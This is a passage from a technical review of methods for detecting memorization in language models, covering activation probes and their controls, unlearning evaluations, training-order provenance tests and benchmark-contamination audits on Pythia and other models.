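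Another experiment shows how much the intervention can disturb legitimate predictions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems until it recited many of the answers. They then applied a similar variant of the intervention to 884 memorized problems and to 166 new problems that the model had solved correctly. The intervention was triggered at least once on every problem in both groups. This alone doesn't show a flaw, because they had set the threshold so that about one token in ten would exceed it on ordinary problems, and each answer could have up to 160 tokens. But accuracy on the new problems fell from 98.2% to 77.7%. When the researchers required the probe's response to exceed the threshold on two tokens in a row, accuracy fell only to 94.0%, but verbatim reproduction dropped by 14.8 percentage points instead of 45.8. Therefore, either the probe direction was not specific to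 memorized answers in this model, or changing activations along v damaged other abilities.

### Measuring memorization in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use a similar comparison to separate memorization from generalization. A language model can compress text, because a token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits to encode. If the target model allows a shorter encoding of a text than the reference does, the difference measures what the target has stored about that particular text. Morris and colleagues call this *unintended memorization* and estimate it as

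bits memorized = log₂ (max(p_target, p_reference) / p_reference)

Each p is now the probability of the whole text. If the target gives the text a higher probability than the reference does, the measure is the sum of ω over the text, converted from nats to bits. Otherwise it is zero. In the phone number example, ω sums to 10.3 nats, or 14.9 bits. Text that the reference can also predict counts as generalization, including answers that a model can calculate, such as the value of 2^100.

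On real text, the reference model was trained on a much larger collection that included the target's training data. It may have memorized some of the same text, which would make the estimate too low. Zhang, Shang and Li found that strong enough exposure in the reference can erase the signal entirely, though the effect should be weaker when the reference has trained on each text only rarely.

The experiments also show why a test of exact reproduction needs unexposed controls. Morris and colleagues trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text, then gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences. Models trained on very little data could complete every training sequence. As the amount of data grew, the completion rate fell and leveled off above zero, where it was almost identical to the rate for sequences the models had never trained on. Generalization could therefore explain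 all of the remaining completions, and it would have been wrong to label them "memorized" because they matched the training data.

### Using the order of the training data

Because developers usually shuffle their training data, researchers get a randomized experiment without having to insert any text. Texts from early and late in training are alike on average, but the model has had more time to forget the early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether one model derives from another.

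Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, explains the effect using OLMo-2 7B. After the model trained once on a new text, its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. So at any later point in training, the model tends to have the lowest loss on the texts it trained on most recently. Potts shows this pattern for batches from five points in a model's training. A model that trained on batches in a different order did not show it on the same texts.

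The test computes the Spearman correlation between each text's position in the training order and the log-probability the model assigns to it. Because the order was random, a model with no connection to that training run can show a correlation only by chance, so the p-values are exact whatever the texts are like. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes much of the variation in how predictable the texts are, so the test needs only about a tenth as much text. The best reference models had been trained on almost the same texts in a different order. The test gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of the more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo.

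These p-values are tiny because the tests combine very large numbers of texts. The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.1 means an AUC of about 0.55 for telling texts in the later half of training from those in the earlier half, so training order is nearly useless for labeling a single passage. It could still serve as a check on a probe, because a probe that scores later texts higher in a model trained on shuffled data must be responding to an effect of training.

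Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that records of training data can be wrong. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Evidence from the order of the data strongly suggests that it trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Zhang, Shang and Li describe using this model as the 2.8-billion-parameter target in some of their Pythia experiments. Most of the texts are in both versions, so their results probably still hold, but counting copies in the documented data would give the wrong numbers for this model.

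### Exposure does not guarantee recall

Models are too small to store most of their training text word for word. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. They estimate that one such model, Llama 3, was trained on about 7 terabytes of data. If a probe were trained on exposure labels alone, most of its positive examples would be text that the model can't recall.

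Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to stronger memorization than spreading them throughout training.

Training on a text can also measurably change a model without making the text recoverable. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared 4 times in its training data than on withheld passages, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. For one of Morris and colleagues' models, a test based on loss identified training texts with a score of 0.97 out of 1, although the model couldn't complete any of them exactly.

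A probe for recall therefore needs labels that reflect both whether the model was trained on a passage and whether it can recite it. The positive examples would be inserted passages that the model can recite, and the negatives would be withheld passages. But selecting inserted passages this way favors those that were already easy to predict. To avoid this bias, researchers could match recited and withheld passages on the loss of Hubble's standard model, which indicates how predictable a passage is without any insertion.

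Researchers would still have to decide what counts as recall. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026) compares three measures of it. The paper calls them "probes", but all three use the model's outputs, not its activations. Fan, Zhuang and Li trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries. Each canary had a secret code of 16 characters, or 13 tokens. They then trained the model further on data without the canaries and measured what changed.

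| Canaries and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, full secret | Exact recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then tasks on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Text canaries, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Weakly learned image canaries, then tasks on screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

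In the first case, the damage affected the last token of the secret, which was the 24th token of the text, so a score based on the first 20 tokens missed it. In the second, about 99% of the change came from the words introducing the secret, and the model still recited every code. The third is ambiguous because the model became better at predicting part of the secret but worse at predicting the whole. The model may just have adapted to the format of the canaries. Fan and colleagues suggest testing this with decoys, which have the same format but a different code.

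The evidence is limited. The changes in loss are tiny, the researchers picked these cases after looking at the results, and two smaller models didn't reproduce all three. In the first case, the drop in recall came from only 3 of the 20 canaries. Still, the first two cases have simple explanations that would apply to any passage with a short secret in a predictable frame. These cases are a reason to label the secret's tokens separately for an activation probe, since a label for the whole passage would also count the introductory words as recall.

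## Testing a probe on passages it has not seen

Even with careful labels, a probe can learn to recognize the particular passages in its training set. Every copy of a text produces almost the same activation, and a linear probe can tell almost any two texts apart by their activations, even if the model has memorized neither. Rupa and Andy therefore test each probe on a passage it has never seen. To succeed, the probe must have found something that several memorized passages have in common.

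### The leave-one-out test

The test uses three versions of each passage, the original and two paraphrases written by Rupa and Andy. The originals are mostly software licences, plus a few other texts such as "lorem ipsum", the pseudo-Latin that designers use as filler. A passage counts as memorized if the model predicts it confidently enough. The first paraphrase keeps the original's style but replaces distinctive terms so that the model no longer reproduces the text. The second departs further from the original. To get more than one activation per text, Rupa and Andy put 24 short neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", in front of each version, one at a time.

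The procedure runs separately at each depth of the model:

1. Set aside one passage and its paraphrase.
2. Train a linear probe on all the other passages, labeling the originals "memorized" and the paraphrases "not memorized".
3. Apply the probe to the 24 copies of the held-out original and the 24 copies of its paraphrase.
4. Repeat this for every passage and average the accuracies.

Rupa and Andy compare the result with two baselines. One shuffles the training labels, much like a control task, and gives an accuracy near 0.5. The other is the *paraphrase null*, which repeats the whole procedure with the first paraphrases in place of the originals and the second paraphrases in place of the first. It measures how well a probe can separate two sets of similar texts when the model has memorized neither. The gap is

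g = accuracy(original against paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase against second paraphrase)

Suppose a probe correctly labels 23 of the 24 copies of the held-out Apache licence and 19 of the 24 copies of its paraphrase. Its accuracy on that passage is 42/48, or 0.875. If the average over all passages is 0.85 and the paraphrase null is 0.60, then g is +0.25.

### Gaps in three models

The gap was positive on average in every model. The averages below leave out the embedding, the model's input before the first layer, where a probe can identify the token directly.

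| Model | Memorized passages | Average gap | Largest gap at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

With a fixed set of seven passages, the average gap ranged from +0.274 to +0.334 across four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. These averages were 5 to 8 standard deviations above the shuffled-label baseline.

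The small number of passages is a serious limitation. The 336 activations come from only 14 texts, the seven passages and their paraphrases, each used with 24 openings. For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy resampled the openings and report a narrow 95% interval of +0.184 to +0.203. Leaving out one passage at a time changed the average gap much more, from +0.095 without the BSD licence to +0.250 without "lorem ipsum".

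The passages are also too similar to one another. At depth 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.958 on each of the four software licences but 0.500 on "lorem ipsum" and on a piece of Python code. In the earlier layers of Mistral-7B, it averaged 0.557 on "lorem ipsum" and between 0.740 and 1.000 on the licences. An earlier version of the paper also used a set of only licences, and the average gap with that set was much larger, at +0.583 in Pythia-70M and +0.699 in Mistral-7B. Much of what the probe detects in these layers therefore seems to be something licences share. At depth 21 of GPT-2 Medium, however, accuracy on "lorem ipsum" and the Python code reached 1.000, so the signal there generalizes to other kinds of text.

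Some of the gaps are also inflated because the paraphrase null is below 0.5, which makes the gap larger than the probe's advantage over guessing. With seven passages, the gap in Pythia-70M peaked at +0.643 at depth 4. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the null at that depth was at most 0.357, which is worse than guessing. The most likely cause is chance, because a few unusual paraphrases can easily lower an average over so few passages. Averaged over the layers, the probe's accuracy was 0.772 and the null was 0.449, so the gap was +0.323, but the probe beat guessing by only 0.272.

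### The same test on an untrained model

A gap that measures memorization should be zero in a model with random weights, which has memorized nothing. Rupa and Andy found an average gap of +0.188 in an untrained Pythia-70M, more than half the +0.323 they found after training.

Probes have often succeeded on untrained networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) cites surprisingly strong results on randomly initialized language models as a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe predicting how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.581 on an untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. Random layers scramble their input but keep much of the information in it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes above-chance scores in untrained language models to this effect, since similarities between the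 input tokens survive the random layers.

The paraphrase null was meant to remove differences of this kind, but it can't remove all of them. Both sets of paraphrases contain substituted words, and the originals don't. If the substitutes tend to be less typical of licences, a probe can learn that difference from six passages and apply it to the seventh. The difference is less useful for telling one set of paraphrases from the other, because both contain substitutes.

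Training did make a difference, because the gap changed with depth in opposite ways in the two models. The untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. The trained model's gap peaked at depth 4. In another control, Rupa and Andy compared 12 memorized openings in Pythia-70M with alternatives that used the same vocabulary. Accuracy at the embedding fell from 0.79 to 0.36, but it remained between 0.64 and 0.73 from layer 2 onward. So vocabulary alone doesn't explain the signal in the later layers.

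But besides individual passages, a model learns general patterns in training, such as which phrases are common and which words are likely to come next, and an untrained model lacks this knowledge too. A better comparison would be a model trained on similar data without the passages, like the standard models in Hubble.

### Memorized or only predictable

Both sets of paraphrases are hard for the model to predict, so the paraphrase null doesn't control for certainty. The hypothetical certainty detector from the first section would separate originals from paraphrases with 0.925 accuracy. If certainty is equally common in both sets of paraphrases, the detector would score 0.5 on the null. Its gap would be +0.425, larger than any average gap in the table, even though it doesn't detect memorization.

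The selection of passages makes this problem worse. Rupa and Andy chose most of their memorized passages by how well the model predicts them, and required that it predict the paraphrases poorly, so the labels depend on predictability.

They addressed part of this with a larger test, using 30 passages they found by searching the Pile, all certainly in the training data. The gap peaked at +0.413, where the probe's accuracy was 10.5 standard deviations above its accuracy with permuted labels. The peak stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 when any one passage was left out. This is the study's strongest evidence that a signal carries over between passages, because the evidence no longer depends on a handful of licences. However, the model reproduced 98.0% of the tokens in the memorized passages and only 35.3% in the controls, so the two sets still differed greatly in predictability.

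None of the paper's other controls matches the texts on predictability either. The control for legal style used 19 invented legal passages with fictional names and dates. At depth 21 of GPT-2 Medium, a probe trained on memorized text labeled only 14.9% of them "memorized", compared with 93.9% at the embedding, so in the later layers the probe does not respond to legal style alone. But the model's average loss was above 2 nats on these passages and at most 0.54 nats on the memorized ones, so a probe that detected only the model's certainty would also have rejected the invented passages.

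One experiment counts against the idea that the probe detects only certainty. Rupa and Andy further trained Pythia-70M on the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492" until the model could complete it with high confidence. They then took a probe trained on naturally memorized licences and tested it on this sentence and a decoy. A certainty detector should have told them apart, but accuracy stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The result also counts against the idea that the probe detects recall in general, because the model could recall the code. Perhaps the probe detects a kind of familiarity that builds up over a long training run, or something specific to licences and similar text.

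They also trained the model on five such secrets at once and ran the leave-one-out test on them. Accuracy averaged 0.44, below the null of 0.70, so the linear probe detected no signal shared across the secrets. A probe for secrets planted through brief extra training may therefore not work on text from the original training run, or the reverse.

Paraphrases repeated in the prompt would test predictability more directly. If the probe still distinguished the originals from these paraphrases, the model's certainty alone could not explain the result, but the probe might be detecting copying from the prompt.

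### Removing the probe direction

To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, Rupa and Andy trained a probe at depth 4 of Pythia-70M, where the gap was largest. They then removed its direction from the residual stream at that depth:

h_new = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. After the change, h·ŵ is zero for every text, so the original probe can no longer distinguish between texts. For new probes trained at the same depth, the gap fell from +0.643 to +0.161. Recall fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, so the typical probability of a correct token remained at least 89% of its earlier value.

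The simplest interpretation is that the probe detects something that accompanies recall without contributing to it, such as familiarity. A steering experiment in an earlier version of the paper is consistent with this. Subtracting 4 units of the probe direction lowered recall by 0.954 nats per token, but subtracting 4 units of a random direction lowered it by nearly as much, 0.745. The gap was larger when steering the opposite way, with 0.829 nats for the probe direction and 0.370 for the random one. The experiment used only one random direction, so it's hard to say whether the probe direction differs from random directions in general.

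The other reading is that the model uses this information but holds it in several places. Removing one direction leaves hundreds of others, and the remaining gap of +0.161 suggests that some of them carry part of the signal. Later layers may also rebuild it. In the earlier version of the projection test, the gap at depth 4 fell from +0.443 to −0.193, but the gap at depth 6 barely changed, from +0.381 to +0.351. If the model can restore the signal two layers later, removing it at depth 4 doesn't show that recall works without it. To favor the first reading over this one, the experiment would need to remove the signal at every depth and confirm that new probes can't find it anywhere.

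### Readings after unlearning

*Unlearning* methods try to remove particular content from a trained model. Researchers usually judge them by whether the model still produces the content, but Rupa and Andy asked whether a probe can still detect it. Their first experiments used a tiny transformer trained to recall a single sentence. Five unlearning methods stopped the recall but left the probe's accuracy at 1.000. This accuracy isn't evidence that the memorization remained, because the probe only had to distinguish one sentence from one decoy, which a probe can do perfectly even if the model has memorized neither.

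A larger version of the experiment is more convincing. The tiny model learned fixed five-digit codes for nine project names, while nine other names got new random codes in every round of training, so the model couldn't memorize them. On held-out names, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 in the last layer. The researchers then trained the model to imitate another model that hadn't been trained on the fixed codes. The lowest probability it gave to any of the nine codes fell from 97.8% to about 0.003%, and its outputs closely matched the other model's. Probes trained afterwards still reached an accuracy of 0.922. Since the model no longer gave the codes high probability, the probes must have detected some other trace of the original training. Their accuracy doesn't show whether that trace would help anyone recover the codes.

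The table compares four published methods with the paper's own, *probe-geometry alignment* (PGA), on Pythia-70M. The results come from an earlier version of the paper. "General ability" compares the model's perplexity (e raised to the average loss) on ordinary sentences before and after unlearning. A value of 50% means that perplexity doubled.

| Method | What the method trains the model to do | Drop in recall (nats per token) | General ability kept | Probe accuracy, last layer |
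|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (original model) | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | Predict the passages badly | 62.2 | 2% | 0.929 |
| NPO | Predict the passages badly, with limits on other changes | 19.0 | 39% | 0.929 |
| RMU | Move the activations at one layer in a random direction | About 0 | 67% | 0.857 |
| IDK | Respond "I don't know" | 1.1 | 79% | 0.929 |
| PGA | Make originals and paraphrases look alike along the probe direction | 3.2 | 89% | 0.000 |

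The accuracies in the last column are based on seven passages and seven paraphrases, so 0.929 means the probe classified 13 of 14 texts correctly, and RMU's lower accuracy comes from one more error. RMU also hardly changed recall, so its result is little evidence of what survives successful unlearning. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text. The probe still scored 0.929 on that model, which suggests that its score can reflect differences between the texts themselves.

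To estimate how high a score can get by chance, Rupa and Andy also permuted the labels 200 times. The 95th percentile of the resulting scores was 0.929, the same as most of the readings in the table. The percentile is not directly comparable with those readings, which are plain accuracies at the last layer, because it is based on the best score at any of five depths, with accuracies below 0.5 counted as if they were above it. Taking the best of several scores raises the result, so the 95th percentile for the last layer alone is probably lower.

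The comparison is still worrying. The original model's best accuracy after the embedding was also 0.929 in this test, or 13 of 14 texts, so it would probably only tie with the top 5% of chance results on the statistic used for the percentile. If the 14 texts behaved like independent coin flips, the chance of at least 13 correct answers would be about 1 in 1,100 at one depth, and still under 1% after allowing for five depths and both directions. Chance results this high were evidently much more common than that. So although most unlearning methods left the probe's score unchanged, seven passages are too few to establish what that score meant. The test with 30 passages is much stronger on that point, but the comparison in the table didn't use it.

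The comparison also lacks a Pythia-70M that never trained on the passages. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) uses image classifiers to show why this matters. After a model unlearned the category "airplane", it stopped giving that answer, but a linear probe could still pick out airplanes from its activations. A probe also did fairly well on a model that had never seen the category, because features learned from other images are enough to recognize an airplane. Similarly, a model that has never seen the MIT licence might still represent it differently from an awkward paraphrase.

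*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a probe that comes closer to measuring recall. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers train a small decoder to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from the activations. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, they find that unlearning mostly leaves the information in the activations and stops the model's output stage from using it. A decoded answer is stronger evidence of recall than a yes-or-no label, provided the decoder didn't learn the answer during its own training.

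### Accuracy far below 50%

PGA's accuracy of 0.000 looks like complete erasure, and the earlier version of the paper presented it that way. But a probe that has no information should be right about half the time. To get all 14 texts wrong, it must be responding to a real difference between them, and reversing its answers would make every one correct. The current version of the paper warns auditors about this mistake and reports *orientation-corrected accuracy* instead:

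corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

The correction replaces any accuracy below 0.5 with one minus that accuracy, so 0.000 becomes 1.000 and 0.5 stays the same. Rupa and Andy checked ten unlearned models with and without the correction, and it changed the conclusion only for the three trained with PGA. The correction also raises the scores of probes that perform at chance. If 14 predictions are made by coin flip, the corrected accuracy averages about 0.60, so a probe's corrected accuracy should be compared with results from permuted labels rather than with 0.5.

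Rupa and Andy attribute the low accuracy to PGA reversing the signal. This is plausible for a probe trained before PGA and applied afterwards, but less so for one trained after PGA, which would learn the reversed direction from its training passages and then label the held-out passage correctly.

The leave-one-out procedure can produce such errors without any shared signal. Suppose there are three passages, and the originals differ from their paraphrases by +2, +1 and −3 along some direction. The differences average zero, so the direction carries no general information about memorization. If the first passage is held out, the other two differences add up to −2, so the probe learns that originals score lower than paraphrases and mislabels the first passage. The same happens when either of the other passages is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. PGA could create this pattern because it pushes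 the differences between originals and paraphrases towards zero and may leave small remainders that cancel out.

Leave-one-out testing is known to produce similar effects elsewhere. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) describes artificial datasets on which a standard classifier scores 0% in this kind of test. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes a related problem with labels. Removing a positive example lowers the average label of the remaining data, so a rule that ignores the inputs and gives the held-out example a higher score when that average is lower can get a perfect AUC. Rupa and Andy avoid this label problem by holding out each original together with its paraphrase, which keeps the labels balanced, but the differences between activations can still cancel.

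Which explanation is right matters when checking whether unlearning worked. In the example with three passages, reversing the probe's answers gives 100% accuracy on those passages but would be no better than guessing on a fourth. Corrected accuracy would then overstate how much information about memorization survived. Testing the reversed probe on memorized passages not used in the PGA training would help decide between the two explanations. If PGA reversed the signal, the reversed probe should also work on those passages.

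## Comparing a probe with what the text alone reveals

If a classifier given only the text scores 80%, a probe's score of 82% on the same examples is very weak evidence that it detects memorization. Rupa and Andy estimated how much a probe gains from textual differences by testing it on two sets of paraphrases. A more direct approach is to train a classifier on features of the text and credit the probe only with its improvement over that classifier.

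*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares three text classifiers with probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a question requires. On 220 questions with misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79.1% of the time and the classifiers about 62%, so the probes detected something these classifiers missed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to tell whether people or AI systems had written German texts. The probes did well, but so did a classifier that used only words and word pairs, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't show that the models represent more than the wording.

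Braun (2026) applies the idea to *benchmark contamination*, in which a model has been trained on the questions later used to test it. Braun tried several simple versions of the comparison on simulated data and replaced them when they failed. Braun also reports that the final version had a serious flaw on real models.

### A comparable reference set

The method compares a suspect set, taken from the benchmark, with a reference set the model has not seen. Braun's *exchangeability requirement* is that, if there were no contamination, someone who read an item could guess which set it came from no better than chance.

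The only exact way to meet this requirement is to split one pool of questions at random before training and train the model on only one half. An approximate way is to commission a matching set. GSM1k contains 1,000 new math problems that match GSM8K in how often people solve them, how many steps they need and how large the answers are. The training and held-out portions of one corpus, such as the Pile, may also be similar enough. Sets split by date don't qualify, and most benchmarks have no suitable reference set. Braun recommends that benchmark creators hold back a random share of their questions.

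### Reading activations before the answer

Braun's probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, before the answer. An activation from after the answer reflects how well that answer matches the model's predictions, so a probe could use it to detect whether the model can solve the question. If the suspect questions were slightly easier, that probe would separate the sets even without memorization.

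Matching the difficulty doesn't solve this problem. A contaminated model does better on the suspect questions because it has seen them. A probe that detects this better performance only remeasures the inflated benchmark score and provides no independent evidence of why the score is high. Braun criticizes the probe by Liu, Zhu and colleagues for this because it read the activation after the whole text and a question asking whether the text was correct.

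*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that the position where a probe reads activations can matter a lot. Its probes predict whether a model will intervene or stay silent. When they read activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, they did only slightly better than a classifier trained on the prompt's words. They did much better after the reasoning, because the activations then contained information the model had worked out.

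For verbatim memorization, the equivalent rule is to read the activation at the end of the prefix, before the continuation begins. The probe could still be detecting certainty rather than memorization, because a model that has memorized a passage may already assign the next word a high probability.

### Why subtraction fails

Braun's text baseline combines the average embedding of a question's tokens, the question's sequences of three to five characters, surface counts such as length and the share of digits, and statistics on how well another language model predicts the text. The other model must not have trained on the questions. If it also predicts the suspect questions more easily, the text itself is probably easier to predict.

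The *excess separability* at a layer is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the accuracy of this baseline. Braun tested it on simulated activations from a model with no contamination, using suspect and reference sets whose texts differed somewhat. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of these simulated audits.

| Number of features in the baseline | 96 | 400 | 1,200 |
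|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the baseline | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.570 |
| False positive rate, largest excess at any layer | 0.030 | 0.530 | 0.988 |
| False positive rate, contrast between layers | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.025 |

The larger baselines were less accurate although the sets differed just as much. A classifier has to estimate a weight for every feature, and more features mean noisier weights when there are only a few hundred examples. A layer as accurate as the smallest baseline would beat the largest one by 8 percentage points, even with no contamination. This gap therefore depends on how many features the researcher chooses, and character sequences alone can supply many thousands.

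Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a different problem with subtraction. Suppose the activations contain only the grammatical information that a word's identity leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. A probe on them would do worse than a baseline that knows the words, because most words are not ambiguous, and subtraction would give a negative result. Their solution is to give one probe both the baseline features and the activations, and give another the baseline features and zeros:

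gain = performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline + zeros)

With this method, they found that the language model RoBERTa retains part-of-speech information in much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. They also note that the gain Pimentel and colleagues proposed is subtraction in practice.

Conditional probing would probably not solve Braun's problem, because its score also rises when the activations make information easier to read. Hewitt and colleagues intended this, since they regard making information easier to read as useful work by the model. But a model can do this for the style of old news reports without having memorized any of them.

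### A contrast between layers

Braun's alternative is to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth:

T = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ

T is a weighted sum of A_ℓ, the probe's balanced accuracy at each layer ℓ. The weights w_ℓ rise with depth and add up to zero, so early layers count negatively and late layers positively. This weighting assumes that differences in wording are already present in the embedding, while recognition of a text emerges only in later layers. Subtracting the same baseline accuracy from every layer leaves T unchanged, so T does not depend on the number of baseline features.

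This works only if textual differences are equally easy to read at every depth. When Braun made them up to 50% easier to read in later layers, the false positive rate rose to 0.717. In a second simulation, designed to be more like a real residual stream, accuracy on uncontaminated data fell from 0.754 at the embedding to 0.657 at the last layer, so T was negative from the start and the test could not detect contamination.

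Braun therefore measures the expected pattern with a *placebo baseline*. A researcher takes two groups of reference items, none of which the model has seen, and trains probes to separate them at every layer. This has the same purpose as Rupa and Andy's paraphrase null. The researcher forms the groups using a surface feature of the text and adjusts the split until they are about as easy to separate at the embedding as the suspect and reference sets. The test then uses

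T_adj = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

where P_ℓ is the accuracy on the two placebo groups. Here is an invented example with three layers:

| | Embedding | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Accuracy, suspect against reference | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, reference against reference | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Without the correction, T is 0.70 − 0.60, or 0.10. Subtracting the placebo groups' difference of 0.67 − 0.60, or 0.07, leaves a T_adj of 0.03. Most of the apparent signal was therefore a textual difference that the probe could read more easily in deeper layers.

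The correction lowered the false positive rate from 0.717 to 0.050 in the first simulation. In the second, it let the test detect a planted signal in 78% of cases. Each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulated audits, so 0.050 means two or three false alarms, and some other settings gave 0.083. The reference set also needs to be twice as large as the suspect set. In the first simulation, the false positive rate was 0.217 with a half-size placebo comparison and 0.067 with a full-size one.

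The drawback of the rising weights is that a signal that peaks in the middle layers and fades by the last one adds little to T, because the negative and positive weights around the middle nearly cancel.

### Refitting the probe after every shuffle

To judge whether T_adj is larger than chance would produce, Braun shuffles the suspect and reference labels many times and recalculates the contrast:

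p = (1 + number of shuffles with a contrast at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The probe has to be refitted after each shuffle. A common shortcut is to keep the fitted probe and resample the test items, but this doesn't account for how the probe would change with different training labels. In simulations without contamination, the shortcut gave false positive rates of up to 0.087, while refitting kept them between 0.020 and 0.025.

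Refitting thousands of probes at every layer would normally take too long. Braun avoids this with ridge regression, which fits the weights by least squares while keeping them small. Its predictions on held-out items have the form

predictions = Πy

where y contains the labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations. A researcher can compute Π once and multiply it by each new set of labels. In Braun's timing test, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a setup of 6.5 seconds. Fitting each probe separately would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

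### Audits of Pythia

Braun ran six audits on two Pythia models. Four compared the Pile's training and validation texts, and two used WikiMIA, which splits its texts by date.

| Model | Texts | Accuracy from text alone | Range of placebo accuracy across layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Pile, GitHub | 0.490 | 3.9 points | p = 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M | Pile, GitHub | 0.494 | 3.1 points | p = 0.96 |
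| Pythia-160M | Pile, Wikipedia | 0.517 | 2.9 points | p = 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | Pile, Wikipedia | 0.521 | 2.7 points | p = 0.94 |
| Pythia-160M | WikiMIA | 0.856 | 29.1 points | No verdict |
| Pythia-410M | WikiMIA | 0.855 | 12.6 points | No verdict |

On WikiMIA, T_adj was positive for both models. Braun draws no conclusion from this because the sets fail the exchangeability requirement, and the data provide no way to separate memorization from the difference in dates. The placebo profiles on WikiMIA rise steeply towards the middle layers and then fall. In Pythia-160M, accuracy at separating two groups of unseen texts varied by 29.1 percentage points across layers, so a test that assumed a flat profile would have been badly wrong.

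Braun also reports a correlation of 0.87 between text-only accuracy and the range of the placebo profile, and takes this as a sign that the correction is largest where it's most needed. That is plausible, but the correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile. Among the four Pile audits, the range falls slightly as text-only accuracy rises.

Braun reads the four results on the Pile as a successful negative control, since Pythia saw most of these texts only about once. However, all four p-values are 0.94 or more, which is suspiciously high. If the test were well calibrated and there were no signal, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and four independent values this high would occur about once in 77,000 tries. The audits aren't independent, because both models read the same kinds of text, but the pattern suggests that the correction subtracts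 too much. One possible reason is that splitting texts by a surface feature always makes the placebo groups somewhat different, while the Pile sets were nearly indistinguishable. A test with this bias would rarely raise false alarms but would also miss weak signals.

The results also fit poorly with memTrace's high score on Wikipedia texts from the Pile. The methods differ in many ways, and Braun tests how accuracy changes with depth rather than how high it is. Still, the mismatch is another reason to suspect that memTrace's score reflects something other than exposure.

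### Audits of deliberately contaminated models

A stronger test requires a model known to have memorized the suspect items. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted benchmark questions a known number of times. One model's training data included 1,000 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, repeated 50 times each.

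They detected the contamination from the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a randomly ordered benchmark file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. The researchers divided the questions into 50 groups, and for each group they computed

s = log-probability in the original order − average log-probability in shuffled orders

They then tested whether s was above zero on average. For PIQA, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁸, too small for their software to represent. With only 50 groups of 20 questions, a p-value that small requires a preference for the original order in practically every group. In a second model, trained on 1 to 7 copies of each benchmark, the test became reliable at about 4 copies.

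The inserted questions were a random part of the PIQA file, so the rest of the file is an ideal reference set. Braun's text baseline separated the two parts with an accuracy of only 0.508 to 0.515. Braun tested models trained on the questions 7 or 50 times, and gave the probe either the question alone (about 7 words) or the full record (about 44 words).

| Copies | Text the probe read | p, placebo treated as exact | SD of the correction / SD of the null | p, with the placebo's uncertainty |
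|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

There are three reasons to doubt that the p-value of 0.0075 reflects a detection. It comes from the model with 7 copies, and 50 copies should have left a stronger trace. For the same questions in the same model, the shorter text gave a T_adj with the opposite sign. The contrast was also not significant before Braun subtracted the placebo baseline.

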